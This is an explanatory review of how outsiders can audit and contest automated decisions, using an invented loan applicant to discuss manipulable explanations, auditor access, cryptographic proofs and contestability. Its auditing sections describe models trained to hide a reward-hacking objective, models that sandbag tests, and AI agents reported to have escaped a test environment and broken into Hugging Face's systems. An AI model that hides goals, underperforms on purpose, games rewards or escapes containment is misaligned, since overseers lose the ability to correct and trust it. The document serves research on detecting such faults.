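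An auditor can learn much more from a mention than from its absence. Suppose an applicant's neighbourhood decides 100 of 1,000 refusals, and the reasoning never mentions it in the other 900. If the reasoning mentions it in 70% of the 100 cases, close to Young's average for hints, a search finds 70 of them. Of the 930 refusals with no mention, 30, or about 3%, still depended on neighbourhood. If the rate is only 12.4%, as with religion and Claude Sonnet 4, the search finds about 12, and 88 of the other 988 refusals, or about 9%, depended on it. At that lower rate, a text that doesn't mention neighbourhood would reduce Lang's estimate of the chance that it decided her case only from 10% to 9%.

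A refused applicant may have only the model's account to go on, and that account could omit the fact that would show the refusal was wrong. Writing about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stresses the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

One such technique is to change a detail in Lang's application and run the model again, as an auditor could with the lender's formula. But a language model may give a different answer the second time even if the application is unchanged. Redwood Research took questions that models had got wrong and asked them again without hints, up to five times in total, and the models got about 41% right at least once. A single changed decision is therefore weak evidence that the detail mattered, so the auditor would have to run both versions of Lang's application many times and compare how often each gets the loan.

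## What does an outsider need in order to check a supplier's explanation?

An auditor can rerun Lang's application only if the lender lets her. Otherwise she has only the lender's letter, written by someone who knew that Lang might use it to dispute the refusal. Bordt and colleagues argue that a lender in this position doesn't need to lie, because a complex model has many defensible explanations and the lender can pick one that gives Lang nothing to dispute.

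### Choosing a convenient explanation

Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. So does a company developing skin cancer software together with the doctors who will use it. Bordt and colleagues call these settings cooperative. They call the setting of a refused loan adversarial, because the applicant wants to challenge the decision and the lender wants it to stand.

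People often trust each other's explanations because they expect to meet again, and someone who keeps giving false reasons loses that trust. Lang will probably deal with this lender only once. She can't demand the one true explanation either, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide a complicated model's output among its features. Every method rests on assumptions that somebody has to choose, and here the lender chooses them. Bordt and colleagues used small public datasets and one invented one to show how much difference these choices make:

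- *The method.* They explained one person's predicted income with four methods. SHAP gave a large role to age, while a method based on counterfactuals put capital gains first.
- *The settings.* Even a single method can give many answers. On a German credit dataset, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals.
- *The model.* Two models of diabetes progression agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain them differently even where they agreed. On the credit data, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals also worked for another model.
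- *The comparison data.* They compared one invented person first with her own group and then with everybody. Almost all of the contribution moved from one feature to another.

Someone reading a model's explanations may not notice even that the model is worthless. Bordt and colleagues trained one breast cancer classifier on real diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

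Most of these results are charts for single individuals. They show that a supplier can change an explanation a great deal, but they don't measure how often a supplier could turn a damaging explanation into a harmless one. In Lang's case, that change is easy to make. Her European lender's original formula gave her a score of −1.3, and her Shapley values divide up the gap between that score and the score of whomever the lender compares her with. The table compares her with the average applicant and then with the average refused applicant.

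| | Lang | Average applicant | Contribution | Average refused applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 35 | +0.25 |
| Debt ratio | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.5 | +0.4 |
| Score | −1.3 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −2.25 | +0.95 |

Every sign has flipped, although neither the model nor Lang has changed. The lender could now write that her income, her debts and her payment record all counted in her favour, and an auditor who redid the sums would find them correct.

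Lang would probably be suspicious of a refusal that listed only points in her favor. A subtler lender could compare her with applicants who, like her, have exactly one late payment. The late payment would then contribute nothing, and the lender would cite only her income and debts, so she would have no reason to check the late payment.

The model in this example is a formula anyone could read, so a readable model doesn't solve the problem if the lender publishes only the contributions. Bordt and colleagues expected inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting.

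A regulator could remove some of this freedom by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance, for example by requiring lenders to compare refused applicants with someone who only just qualified, as Shanklin and colleagues prefer. Such a rule can be useful as long as the lender can't change it after seeing the results, even though Bordt and colleagues are right that no choice is uniquely correct. But the lender would still choose the model, and could pick whichever of several equally accurate models had the most convenient explanations. Suppliers can also design explanations to mislead.

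### Testing the model instead

Bordt and colleagues advise examiners who can run a model to test its decisions themselves and ignore the supplier's explanations. For example, an examiner who suspects that a lender's model discriminates can submit her own test loan applications and compare how the model treats different groups. She would learn less from the lender's explanations, because the lender has no reason to pick ones that would reveal discrimination.

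This is good advice for the auditor's question about neighbourhoods, but not for Lang's question about a single decision. She still needs the lender to make a claim about her own case that the auditor can test, such as a counterfactual.

Bordt and colleagues also consider an examiner who has the source code and the training data. She can confirm that the lender computed its explanations properly, and can retrain the model with other settings to see what changes. But if the lender made a defensible choice that happened to suit its own interests, she still has no grounds for calling that choice wrong. Examining a system that a large team built would also take many skilled staff.

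### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes which methods an auditor can use with each kind of access. It takes the black-, grey- and white-box categories from security and software testing, and adds "outside-the-box" access, which lets the auditor see records of how the supplier built and uses the model. The table applies these categories to Lang's lender.

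| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The model's output for any application she submits | Whether a counterfactual is true, and whether changing the neighbourhood changes decisions |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Some internal values, such as exact probabilities or the outputs of certain units | How close a refusal was to the threshold, and whether an output fits the application it supposedly belongs to |
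| Full internals ("white-box") | The weights, and the ability to retrain the model | Whether a network has learned to represent ethnicity, and which unusual applications make it fail |
| Records ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests | Whether the old loan records contained errors, and why the lender chose this model and this explanation method |

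An auditor can find a fault by querying the model, but cannot prove that the model has no faults with any finite number of queries unless they make further assumptions. A supplier that knows which cases the auditor will test can also correct the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an application would affect the score most. She can also look for stronger evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's internal values whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could use the same method to test whether the lender's network represents applicants' ethnicity.

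Even if the classifier finds ethnicity in the network, the network may not use it. Lan and colleagues recommend checking this by changing the internal values and seeing whether the output changes. An auditor should ask for this, and for the same test on a scrambled network, before believing a lender's claims about the inside of its network.

Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), are more positive about queries. They consider query access the minimum for an informative audit, and note that it works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. Query results are also certain to match how the system behaves, which nobody can guarantee for an explanation of its internal parts. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more than query access. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to run queries, so they disagree with Cen and Alur less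 than their paper's title suggests.

Later work pays more attention to who has which access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes what investigators can reach after an incident. A company that owns a model can examine everything. A company that rents one has the logs, the prompts and a record of any tools the model used, but not the weights or training data. An outside regulator typically starts with only inputs and outputs. So if Lang's lender rents a language model, it can't give an auditor full access because it doesn't have full access itself.

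*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often find behaviour that never appears in a company's own tests.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for outside evaluators that combine access to the model with information about it, from queries with minimal information to full internals with comprehensive information. They match these levels to the standards for "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and expect to revise the levels as practices change.

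### How much does deeper access help?

Suppliers resist giving access to their models, so it is important to know when something else could substitute for access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied the access, number of queries and computing power available to a simulated auditor, a small neural network that they trained separately for each combination.

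In one task, the auditor had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Except for the smallest auditors, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This difference in predictions depends only on the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs more of them.

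The same is true at Lang's lender. Suppose it approves about half of all applicants, and an auditor submits 50 applications from each of two neighbourhoods. The standard error of the difference in approval rates is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points, so she could easily miss a real gap of 5 points. With 5,000 applications from each neighbourhood, the standard error falls to 1 point, and she could detect that gap without inspecting the weights.

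However, an outsider can't rely on queries if the supplier answers them dishonestly. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditor rated a false reply as more suspicious than an honest one. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no predictions, it did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and more queries didn't help. Access to exact scores and internal values raised the average to about 69%, but an average auditor would still have missed many false replies.

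The last task was to detect lies by four language models. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internal values ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply about 90% of the time. With 100 transcripts and internal values from one layer, an auditor did so 92% of the time. An auditor with the most data and full access reached 99% on the kind of lie it was trained on but averaged 67% on other kinds. On some of those other kinds, more data or more access made the auditor worse, perhaps because it had learned the peculiarities of the lies it was trained on.

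The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and invented data, so the figures won't carry over to a real lender. But the pattern has a more general explanation, which is that an auditor can measure unequal treatment from outputs but needs something more to know that the outputs are genuine.

### Finding a fault that the supplier hides

Auditors in these experiments knew what they were looking for, but in 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden fault without being told what it was. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how one team trained a language model to pursue a secret objective and avoid revealing it. Other teams then examined the model without knowing the objective.

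The secret objective was to exploit flaws in the *reward model*, a second model that scores answers during training. The researchers had trained the language model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or add unnecessary decimal places. The auditors had to discover that the model wrote odd answers because of this objective.

Three of the four teams succeeded, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth, which didn't have the data, failed. According to Goyal and colleagues, that team could only query the model. It also lacked the weights, so the exercise can't show which of the two it needed. A more skilled team with the same access might have succeeded.

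The training data was unusually revealing because it contained documents that described the flaws outright. Lang's lender has old loan records, which are not going to include an explanation that the model penalises a neighbourhood. An auditor could still find the pattern in the records, but it would take much more work.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using one with public weights. Asking the original model to write the user's next message had exposed its objective in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to continue a text about an assistant with strange habits had done so in 11.4%. These methods almost never worked on the rebuilt model. Inside the rebuilt model, the researchers found a pattern that was active whenever the model exploited one of the flaws. They did not recruit teams of auditors, so they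 don't know whether anyone starting from scratch would have understood what the pattern meant.

That uncertainty matters because hidden faults look obvious in hindsight. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a similar exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), on models that deliberately underperform in tests. Several methods looked promising only after the exercise, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have helped during the exercise. They had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often auditors succeed. Bricken and colleagues point out in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that human teams also can't repeat the same exercise once they know the answer.

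In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor, because it can start each attempt afresh. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. The agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

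| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes many varied prompts (three versions) | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversation, plus internal adjustments meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confessing. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and didn't understand it. Sometimes a tool distracted it, as when the adjusted models falsely confessed to faults and the agent wasted time on them.

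This shows that access to internals is of little value to an auditor who lacks the skill or the time to use it. It doesn't show that auditors can do without internals, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence. The score is also generous, because an auditor who accused Lang's lender of ten faults and was right about one would count as successful.

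### Protecting the supplier's secrets

A lender may have a good reason to keep its model secret, since competitors could copy it. Casper and colleagues describe several ways for an auditor to examine a model without taking a copy of it.

The lender could give the auditor remote access through software that runs any test she asks for without giving her the weights. It could also give her a mock version of the model and data to write her tests on, then run those tests on the real model and data. Such systems are hard to design because some results could allow her to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which the supplier can object to a request and somebody else decides whether to allow it.

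Alternatively, the auditor can work in a secure room at the supplier's offices. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report.

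On-site access doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An auditor who visited Lang's lender on these terms might never learn which explanations the lender had considered and rejected.

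A lender can also disclose its model in confidence to a court or a regulator, and European law provides for this in some cases. Unlike a private auditor, a court can order disclosure and decide whether the lender's claim to secrecy is justified. Lang would learn the court's conclusion without seeing the weights, so she would have to rely on the court to understand them or appoint somebody who does.

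### Proving that an explanation came from the model

None of these arrangements guarantees that the model the auditor examined is the one that refused Lang. The lender might update its model the following week, or show the auditor a different one. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want reports to state the conditions under which the conclusions hold, and the conclusions to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

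Cryptography offers a more direct solution, called a *zero-knowledge proof*. It lets the lender prove a statement about its model without revealing the weights. For Lang, it could work as follows:

1. Before making any decisions, the lender publishes a *commitment* to its model. This is a short string of characters computed from the weights. It reveals nothing about them, but the lender can't later find different weights that match it.
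2. The lender refuses Lang and sends her an explanation.
3. It also sends a proof that the committed model, given the figures in her file, produces her score, and that an agreed method produces the explanation.
4. Lang's software, or an auditor's, checks the proof against the commitment.

A valid proof rules out the trick in Goyal and colleagues' second task, where the developer reported the response to a different input. The auditors in that task needed internal values to catch even some of the false replies, but with a proof anyone could catch them all without seeing those values. The lender also couldn't invent contributions that merely add up to the right total.

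The main drawback is that producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and the amount grows with the model's size. Explanation methods that run the model thousands of times, as LIME does, require even more. Checking a proof can take little computation, which is important because the applicant or her auditor has to do it.

However, a proof guarantees only that the lender followed the agreed procedure. If that procedure lets the lender choose the comparison group, the lender could pick one that makes all three of Lang's contributions positive and prove that result. If the procedure is LIME, which generates its variations at random, it must also fix the random numbers. Otherwise, the lender could run it repeatedly and send the result it liked best. And if Lang's record includes a late payment that isn't hers, a proof would still confirm that the model processed it correctly.

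### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Most of these checks depend on an assessor who is willing to report bad news. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers undergo outside assessments voluntarily and have considerable control over the terms. An assessor who embarrasses a developer may not get to see its next model, so assessors may soften their conclusions even if nobody asks them to.

Funding adds to the pressure, because the organisations that assess advanced AI currently rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk that auditors competing for contracts from the companies they audit will approve whatever they are shown, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have an interest in more auditing, but their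 criticism also applies to their own organisations.

Shopping for a favorable auditor is a greater risk with explanations than with financial accounts, because competent analysts can disagree about an explanation without either being careless. If each auditor independently has a 20% chance of approving a misleading explanation, a lender that consults five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one who approves, and it need not disclose that it consulted the other four.

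Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. The auditor, not the company, should be able to decide what to measure. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

They list other sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and business customers who rely on the systems. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works, and they don't recommend one.

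For Lang, a fund run by a regulator looks better than an insurer. Insurers want to know about faults that could cost them money. If the lender wrongly refuses one applicant, it loses the profit on one loan, and the insurer may lose nothing. The insurer would have a stronger reason to look for discrimination against a whole neighbourhood, which could lead to an expensive lawsuit.

Independence can also conflict with access. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few evaluators who work inside AI companies and see a great deal with a larger number of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. A regulator could use both at Lang's lender. An evaluator on site could confirm which model is in use and inspect the records. Outside auditors, whom the lender neither chose nor paid, could send the lender test applications.

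## What evidence lets a person overturn a decision?

To get her loan refusal reversed, Lang needs evidence that the European lender made a mistake. The lender's letter to her might not contain any, even if an auditor confirms that everything in it is true of the lender's model.

### Changing a decision and disputing it

Recourse, or advice on getting a different answer, assumes that the present decision is correct. If Lang owes €20,000, as her file says, the lender can advise her to bring her debts below about €2,700. Once she does, she will be a safer borrower and the lender will be right to approve her. Contestability assumes instead that Lang would repay the loan as things stand, and that the lender should correct its decision without her changing anything.

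Huang and Grote point out that advice and evidence of discrimination also tend to require different facts. Advice has to concern something Lang can change, such as her debts, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns something she can't, such as her age or ethnicity.

A mistake in the file is an exception. If Lang owes €2,000 and a clerk typed an extra zero, she can tell from the figure of €2,700 that the typing error is why she was refused the loan. The lender would send the same letter whether or not the file was wrong, and only Lang could tell whether it contained advice or evidence.

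### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own aims, and define three kinds of decision:

- The *normatively correct* decision matches what would actually happen. The lender approves people who would repay and refuses people who wouldn't.
- The *epistemically correct* decision applies the lender's threshold to the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's true features. Lang's European lender should approve everyone whose true probability exceeds 50%.
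- The *actual* decision applies the same threshold to the model's estimate, using the features on file.

Suppose 100 applicants have exactly Lang's features and 30 of them would repay. The lender follows its rule correctly if it refuses all 100, so every refusal is epistemically correct. But 30 of the refusals are normatively incorrect, and nobody can tell in advance which 30.

Freiesleben and colleagues then rank what an applicant might be able to show, from the strongest grounds for reversing a decision to the weakest.

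| Level | What Lang would show | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features justify a loan under the lender's own rule | Wrong figures in her file, or equally good models that disagree about her |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides wrongly about her or someone similar to her | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
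| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar to her | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so the two lower levels give the lender little reason to change its mind about Lang.

### Why explanations only reveal errors nearby

People usually spot a bad decision because it breaks a rule of thumb, such as that similar people should get the same answer. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found a refused applicant who would have got the loan by asking for slightly more money, 1,382 instead of 1,344. Two nearly identical applications received different answers, which looks absurd. If they deserved the same answer, one of the decisions was wrong, but it may have been the approval. The example therefore doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake, though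 the applicant might well think it does.

(The tree was an intentionally overfitted example. It was right about 68% of the test cases, and approving everybody would have been right about 70%.)

A simpler model shows how a correct refusal can look like a mistake. Suppose a lender rates applicants with a single number x between 0 and 1, and an applicant's true probability of repaying is exactly x. The threshold is 50%, so the lender should approve everyone with x above 0.5. But its model is badly wrong. It estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

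Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because its model estimates her probability of repaying at 40%, when the true probability is 20%. Her counterfactual is an applicant who gets a loan because the model estimates his probability at 52%, when the true probability is 26%. She can fairly complain that the two of them are almost the same. But the lender should have refused both, so correcting the real error she has found would mean taking away the other applicant's loan.

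LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose it gives income a negative weight, although a higher income makes repayment more likely. If the linear model's average squared error is smaller than the variance that income contributes to it, the real model's estimates must be wrong somewhere near the applicant. Otherwise, the negative weight could be LIME's mistake. Even if the estimates are wrong, every decision nearby may be right. In the invented model, the estimate falls as x rises from just above 0.5 to 0.7, when it should rise. But it never drops below 60%, and everyone in that range should get a loan.

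An anchor for refusal can conflict with a rule that certain facts are reason enough to lend. If the anchor has 95% precision, the lender approves at most 5% of the similar applicants who fit it. So if more than 5% of those applicants also meet a correct rule for lending, the lender must be refusing someone it should approve.

Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample for anchors involves someone who falls just outside the rule of thumb, and the result is less persuasive for someone inside it. If Lang satisfied a rule that had no exceptions, the rule alone would prove that refusing her was wrong, and she wouldn't need the anchor. But such rules are hard to find. Even a very high salary doesn't justify a loan if the applicant also has large debts or an unstable job history.

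### A wrong figure in the file

The most straightforward evidence is proof that the lender used a wrong figure. Suppose Lang shows that she owes €2,000, so her debt ratio is 0.05 and not 0.5. Her score becomes:

s = −1 + 2 − 0.15 − 0.8 = 0.05

This is above zero, so the lender should have granted the loan under its own rule. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, assuming the model itself makes correct decisions, such a refusal is epistemically contestable. A lender could deny that assumption, but it would then have to explain why it relies on the model.

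Correcting one error may not overturn a decision, but correcting several together can. Suppose the late payment isn't Lang's and she actually owes €13,000. Removing the late payment alone wouldn't get her the loan, and correcting the debt alone gives a score of −0.775, which is also too low. Correcting both gives 0.025, and she gets the loan. If Lang disputes one figure at a time, she could lose both disputes and give up.

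For this reason, Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to tell applicants what information it holds about them and let them try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. Lenders worry that this would expose their models, and for simple models the risk is real. Lang's lender uses a formula with four unknown numbers. Anyone who knew its general form could calculate them from the exact probabilities for four well-chosen applications. The lender could reduce this risk by answering only "approved" or "refused", which is all Lang needs to show that the correct figures would have changed the decision.

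### Equally good models that disagree

Lang may also have been unlucky in which model the lender chose. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers the computer starts from. If the lender trained the model again with different choices, it would get a slightly different model that predicted about as well overall. Such equally good models can give the same person different decisions, which is called *predictive multiplicity*.

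Suppose the lender trains 20 of these models, and 7 would approve Lang while 13 would refuse her. If she ought to get the loan, 13 of the models are wrong about her. If she ought not to, 7 are wrong. So whatever the correct decision is, at least 7 in 20 are wrong, which gives an estimated lower bound of

min(7/20, 13/20) = 0.35

on the chance of error.

That number is the chance that a model drawn at random from the lender's process would be wrong about Lang, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. The 13 models that refuse her are either all right or all wrong, and counting them doesn't show which. A lender could even defend the refusal by pointing out that most of the models refuse her.

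The bound also assumes that the figures in her file are correct. If all 20 models used the same mistyped debt of €20,000, they might all refuse her, and the bound would be zero. The estimate also tends to be too low in small samples. If the lender's process were equally likely to produce a model that approves Lang or one that refuses her, the true bound would be 0.5, but samples of 20 models would give about 0.41 on average.

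The lender must draw the models at random and without looking at Lang's features. Otherwise it could train hundreds of models and show her 20 that all refuse her.

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. The corrected debt figure is strong enough for both. A split of 7 to 13 looks more like a reason for a review, because it shows the lender's data and methods don't settle Lang's case. A reviewer would then need something else to settle it.

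### Evidence the model never saw

The model considers only three facts about Lang. It leaves out others that might apply to her, such as €60,000 in savings or a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts *overruling evidence* if taking them into account would change the correct decision. They compare this to a student accused of cheating who shows the professor her drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The new evidence can matter even if nobody made a mistake with the original evidence.

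They support this with a principle associated with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 applicants with Lang's features would repay. Suppose 25 of the 100 have large savings, and 20 of those 25 would repay. If the lender ignores savings, it refuses everyone and makes 30 mistakes. If it approves the 25 savers, it wrongly approves 5 people and wrongly refuses 10, which makes 15 mistakes.

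Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, with ideal models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The argument works for a threshold of 50%, but it can fail for other thresholds, including the 70% that Lang's American lender uses. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 72% chance of repaying. The lender approves them all, and 56 default. The lender then learns from new evidence that half of them have a 69% chance and half have a 75% chance. It now refuses the first half, 69 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second half, 25 of whom default, so its mistakes rise from 56 to 94.

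The lender's profit still rises, from $4,000 to $5,000, if it earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, as in Google's example. So the extra evidence is justified if the lender weighs its mistakes by what they cost it. But wrongful refusals also harm applicants, and more applicants are now wrongly refused.

There are also two practical difficulties. First, the lender has no model that includes savings or job contracts, so Lang has to argue that they make her likely enough to repay, and the two sides end up negotiating. Second, she will send only the evidence that helps her. An applicant who has savings but is about to lose her job will mention only the savings. The principle requires all the evidence, so the lender would have to ask its own questions.

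### Will the lender keep to its own standards?

All three kinds of evidence rely on something the lender already accepts. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the two sides have to settle most disputes by negotiation, without a court. They acknowledge that their account assumes both sides want correct decisions, and they leave open who should supply the evidence or mediate when either side does not.

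Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied how institutions respond in practice. They analysed 43 cases from around the world in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. The institutions often tried to avoid the question of whether the decision was right:

- *Denying responsibility.* Air Canada claimed that its chatbot, which had misled a customer, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.
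- *Denying harm.* A vice-president of NEDA, an American eating disorder organisation, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, and the organisation admitted the problem only after public scrutiny.
- *Withholding evidence.* Idaho claimed that the formula it used to set budgets for disabled people's care was a trade secret.
- *Making small concessions.* Officials in Arkansas adjusted the home-care hours of individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the algorithm that had cut them.

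In four of the cases, including the one over the algorithm that set British students' A-level grades in 2020, the institution gave way within a year. In all four, the harm was obvious, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution had an easy alternative.

These cases don't show how often suppliers resist, because Pi and colleagues relied on public records and searched for words such as "lawsuit" and "protest". A bank that corrected a debt figure after a phone call wouldn't make the news. But the cases do show that a supplier can have good evidence and still not act on it.

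Even a lender acting in good faith may not want to look for its mistakes. Suppose a review costs $100, one review in five uncovers a wrongful refusal, and correcting that refusal gives the lender a loan worth $300. The lender spends $500 on reviews for each $300 it gains, so it loses money by checking whether it has met its own standard for who should get a loan.

### Disputing the rule itself

Lang might agree that the lender applied its rule correctly but still object to the rule. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) distinguishes an explanation of a decision, which gives the facts behind it, from a justification, which gives reasons for thinking it acceptable. A bank might explain that it refused a loan because the applicant's debts exceeded a limit. It might justify the refusal by saying that lending above the limit would break its responsible lending policy and leave the applicant with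 debts she can't afford. She can dispute the explanation by showing that the debt figure is wrong, or the justification by arguing that fairness should override the policy.

Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people want to know why an automated decision is justified, as well as how the system produced it, because they see the decision as expressing the intentions and values of the institution behind it.

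Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical objections aside because other researchers have already discussed them widely. This omission also limits their verdict on explanations. Huang and Grote argue that a counterfactual can be strong evidence when it concerns something the decision should never depend on. If an employer's model would have offered Kenji an interview had he been white, he has grounds to demand a review. He doesn't need to show which of the two decisions predicts job performance better, because the decision shouldn't have changed with his race.

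He should be able to use that counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got him the interview. But an employer that chooses which counterfactual to send will presumably send the one about experience. Sending all the relevant ones is difficult, because a model might treat a person differently only for a combination of characteristics, such as being both white and male. With three two-valued characteristics, there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own, and Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar suggestion.

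Some challenges also need evidence from outside the model. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs because of his personality test results. A counterfactual could show that better results would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his illness had affected the results and was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

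### A broader definition

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability as a property of the whole system. By this definition, a system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge and influence its present decisions or how it makes future ones. Besides correcting individual decisions, challenges should help the supplier find weaknesses in its model and make clear who is responsible for it.

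The formal definition has two parts. Every explanation must lead to an action the recipient can take, and a successful challenge must be able to correct the decision or change the system. The overall measure is a weighted sum of these two parts and the success rate of the least successful group. If 60% of applicants with lawyers win their challenges and 10% of those without lawyers do, the measure uses the 10% rate.

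This keeps a supplier from relying only on the successes of its best-equipped customers. But a success rate is hard to interpret by itself. A lender that rarely makes mistakes will mostly receive unfounded challenges and rightly reject them, so it could have a lower success rate than a careless lender with many mistakes to correct.

Moreira and colleagues also propose a questionnaire to score systems. It covers practical matters that Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions leave out, such as whether challengers can get assistance, fee waivers and protection from retaliation, and whether there are deadlines for a reply. However, suppliers fill it in themselves, and it measures the quality of explanations by user ratings, even though people often believe they understand an explanation when they don't.

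The narrow definition is more useful for deciding whether Lang should get her loan because it specifies what she has to prove, though the broad one is better for identifying why she might never get the chance to do so.

### What people need in practice

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 European experts on AI regulation, some of whom had helped draft the European Union's AI Act. One task concerned a real system that the French family benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. The system covers 13 million households, and the agency flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. The experts first advised a fictional woman whom the system had flagged, then the agency.

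One expert said that she "doesn't stand a chance", because the system's designers had chosen indicators that count against people like her and that she can hardly change. The French system uses logistic regression, the same kind of readable formula as Lang's lender. So a person may have few grounds to contest an individual decision even when anyone could check the model by hand, and if officials applied a bad policy correctly, the policy itself needs to change.

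Several experts preferred collective challenges, such as class actions or campaigns by civil society organisations, to individual complaints. They also distinguished going to court from other channels, such as mediation or an ombudsman. One pointed out that people can't properly exercise a right to contest without help. Another warned that if the agency did all this well, it would be overwhelmed with requests. These are the opinions of a small group, partly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, but they fit Pi and colleagues' cases, in which coalitions often kept a challenge going.

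The stakes in welfare can be higher than in lending. Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that agencies using fraud detection algorithms have wrongly accused thousands of people around the world, causing harms such as bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma.

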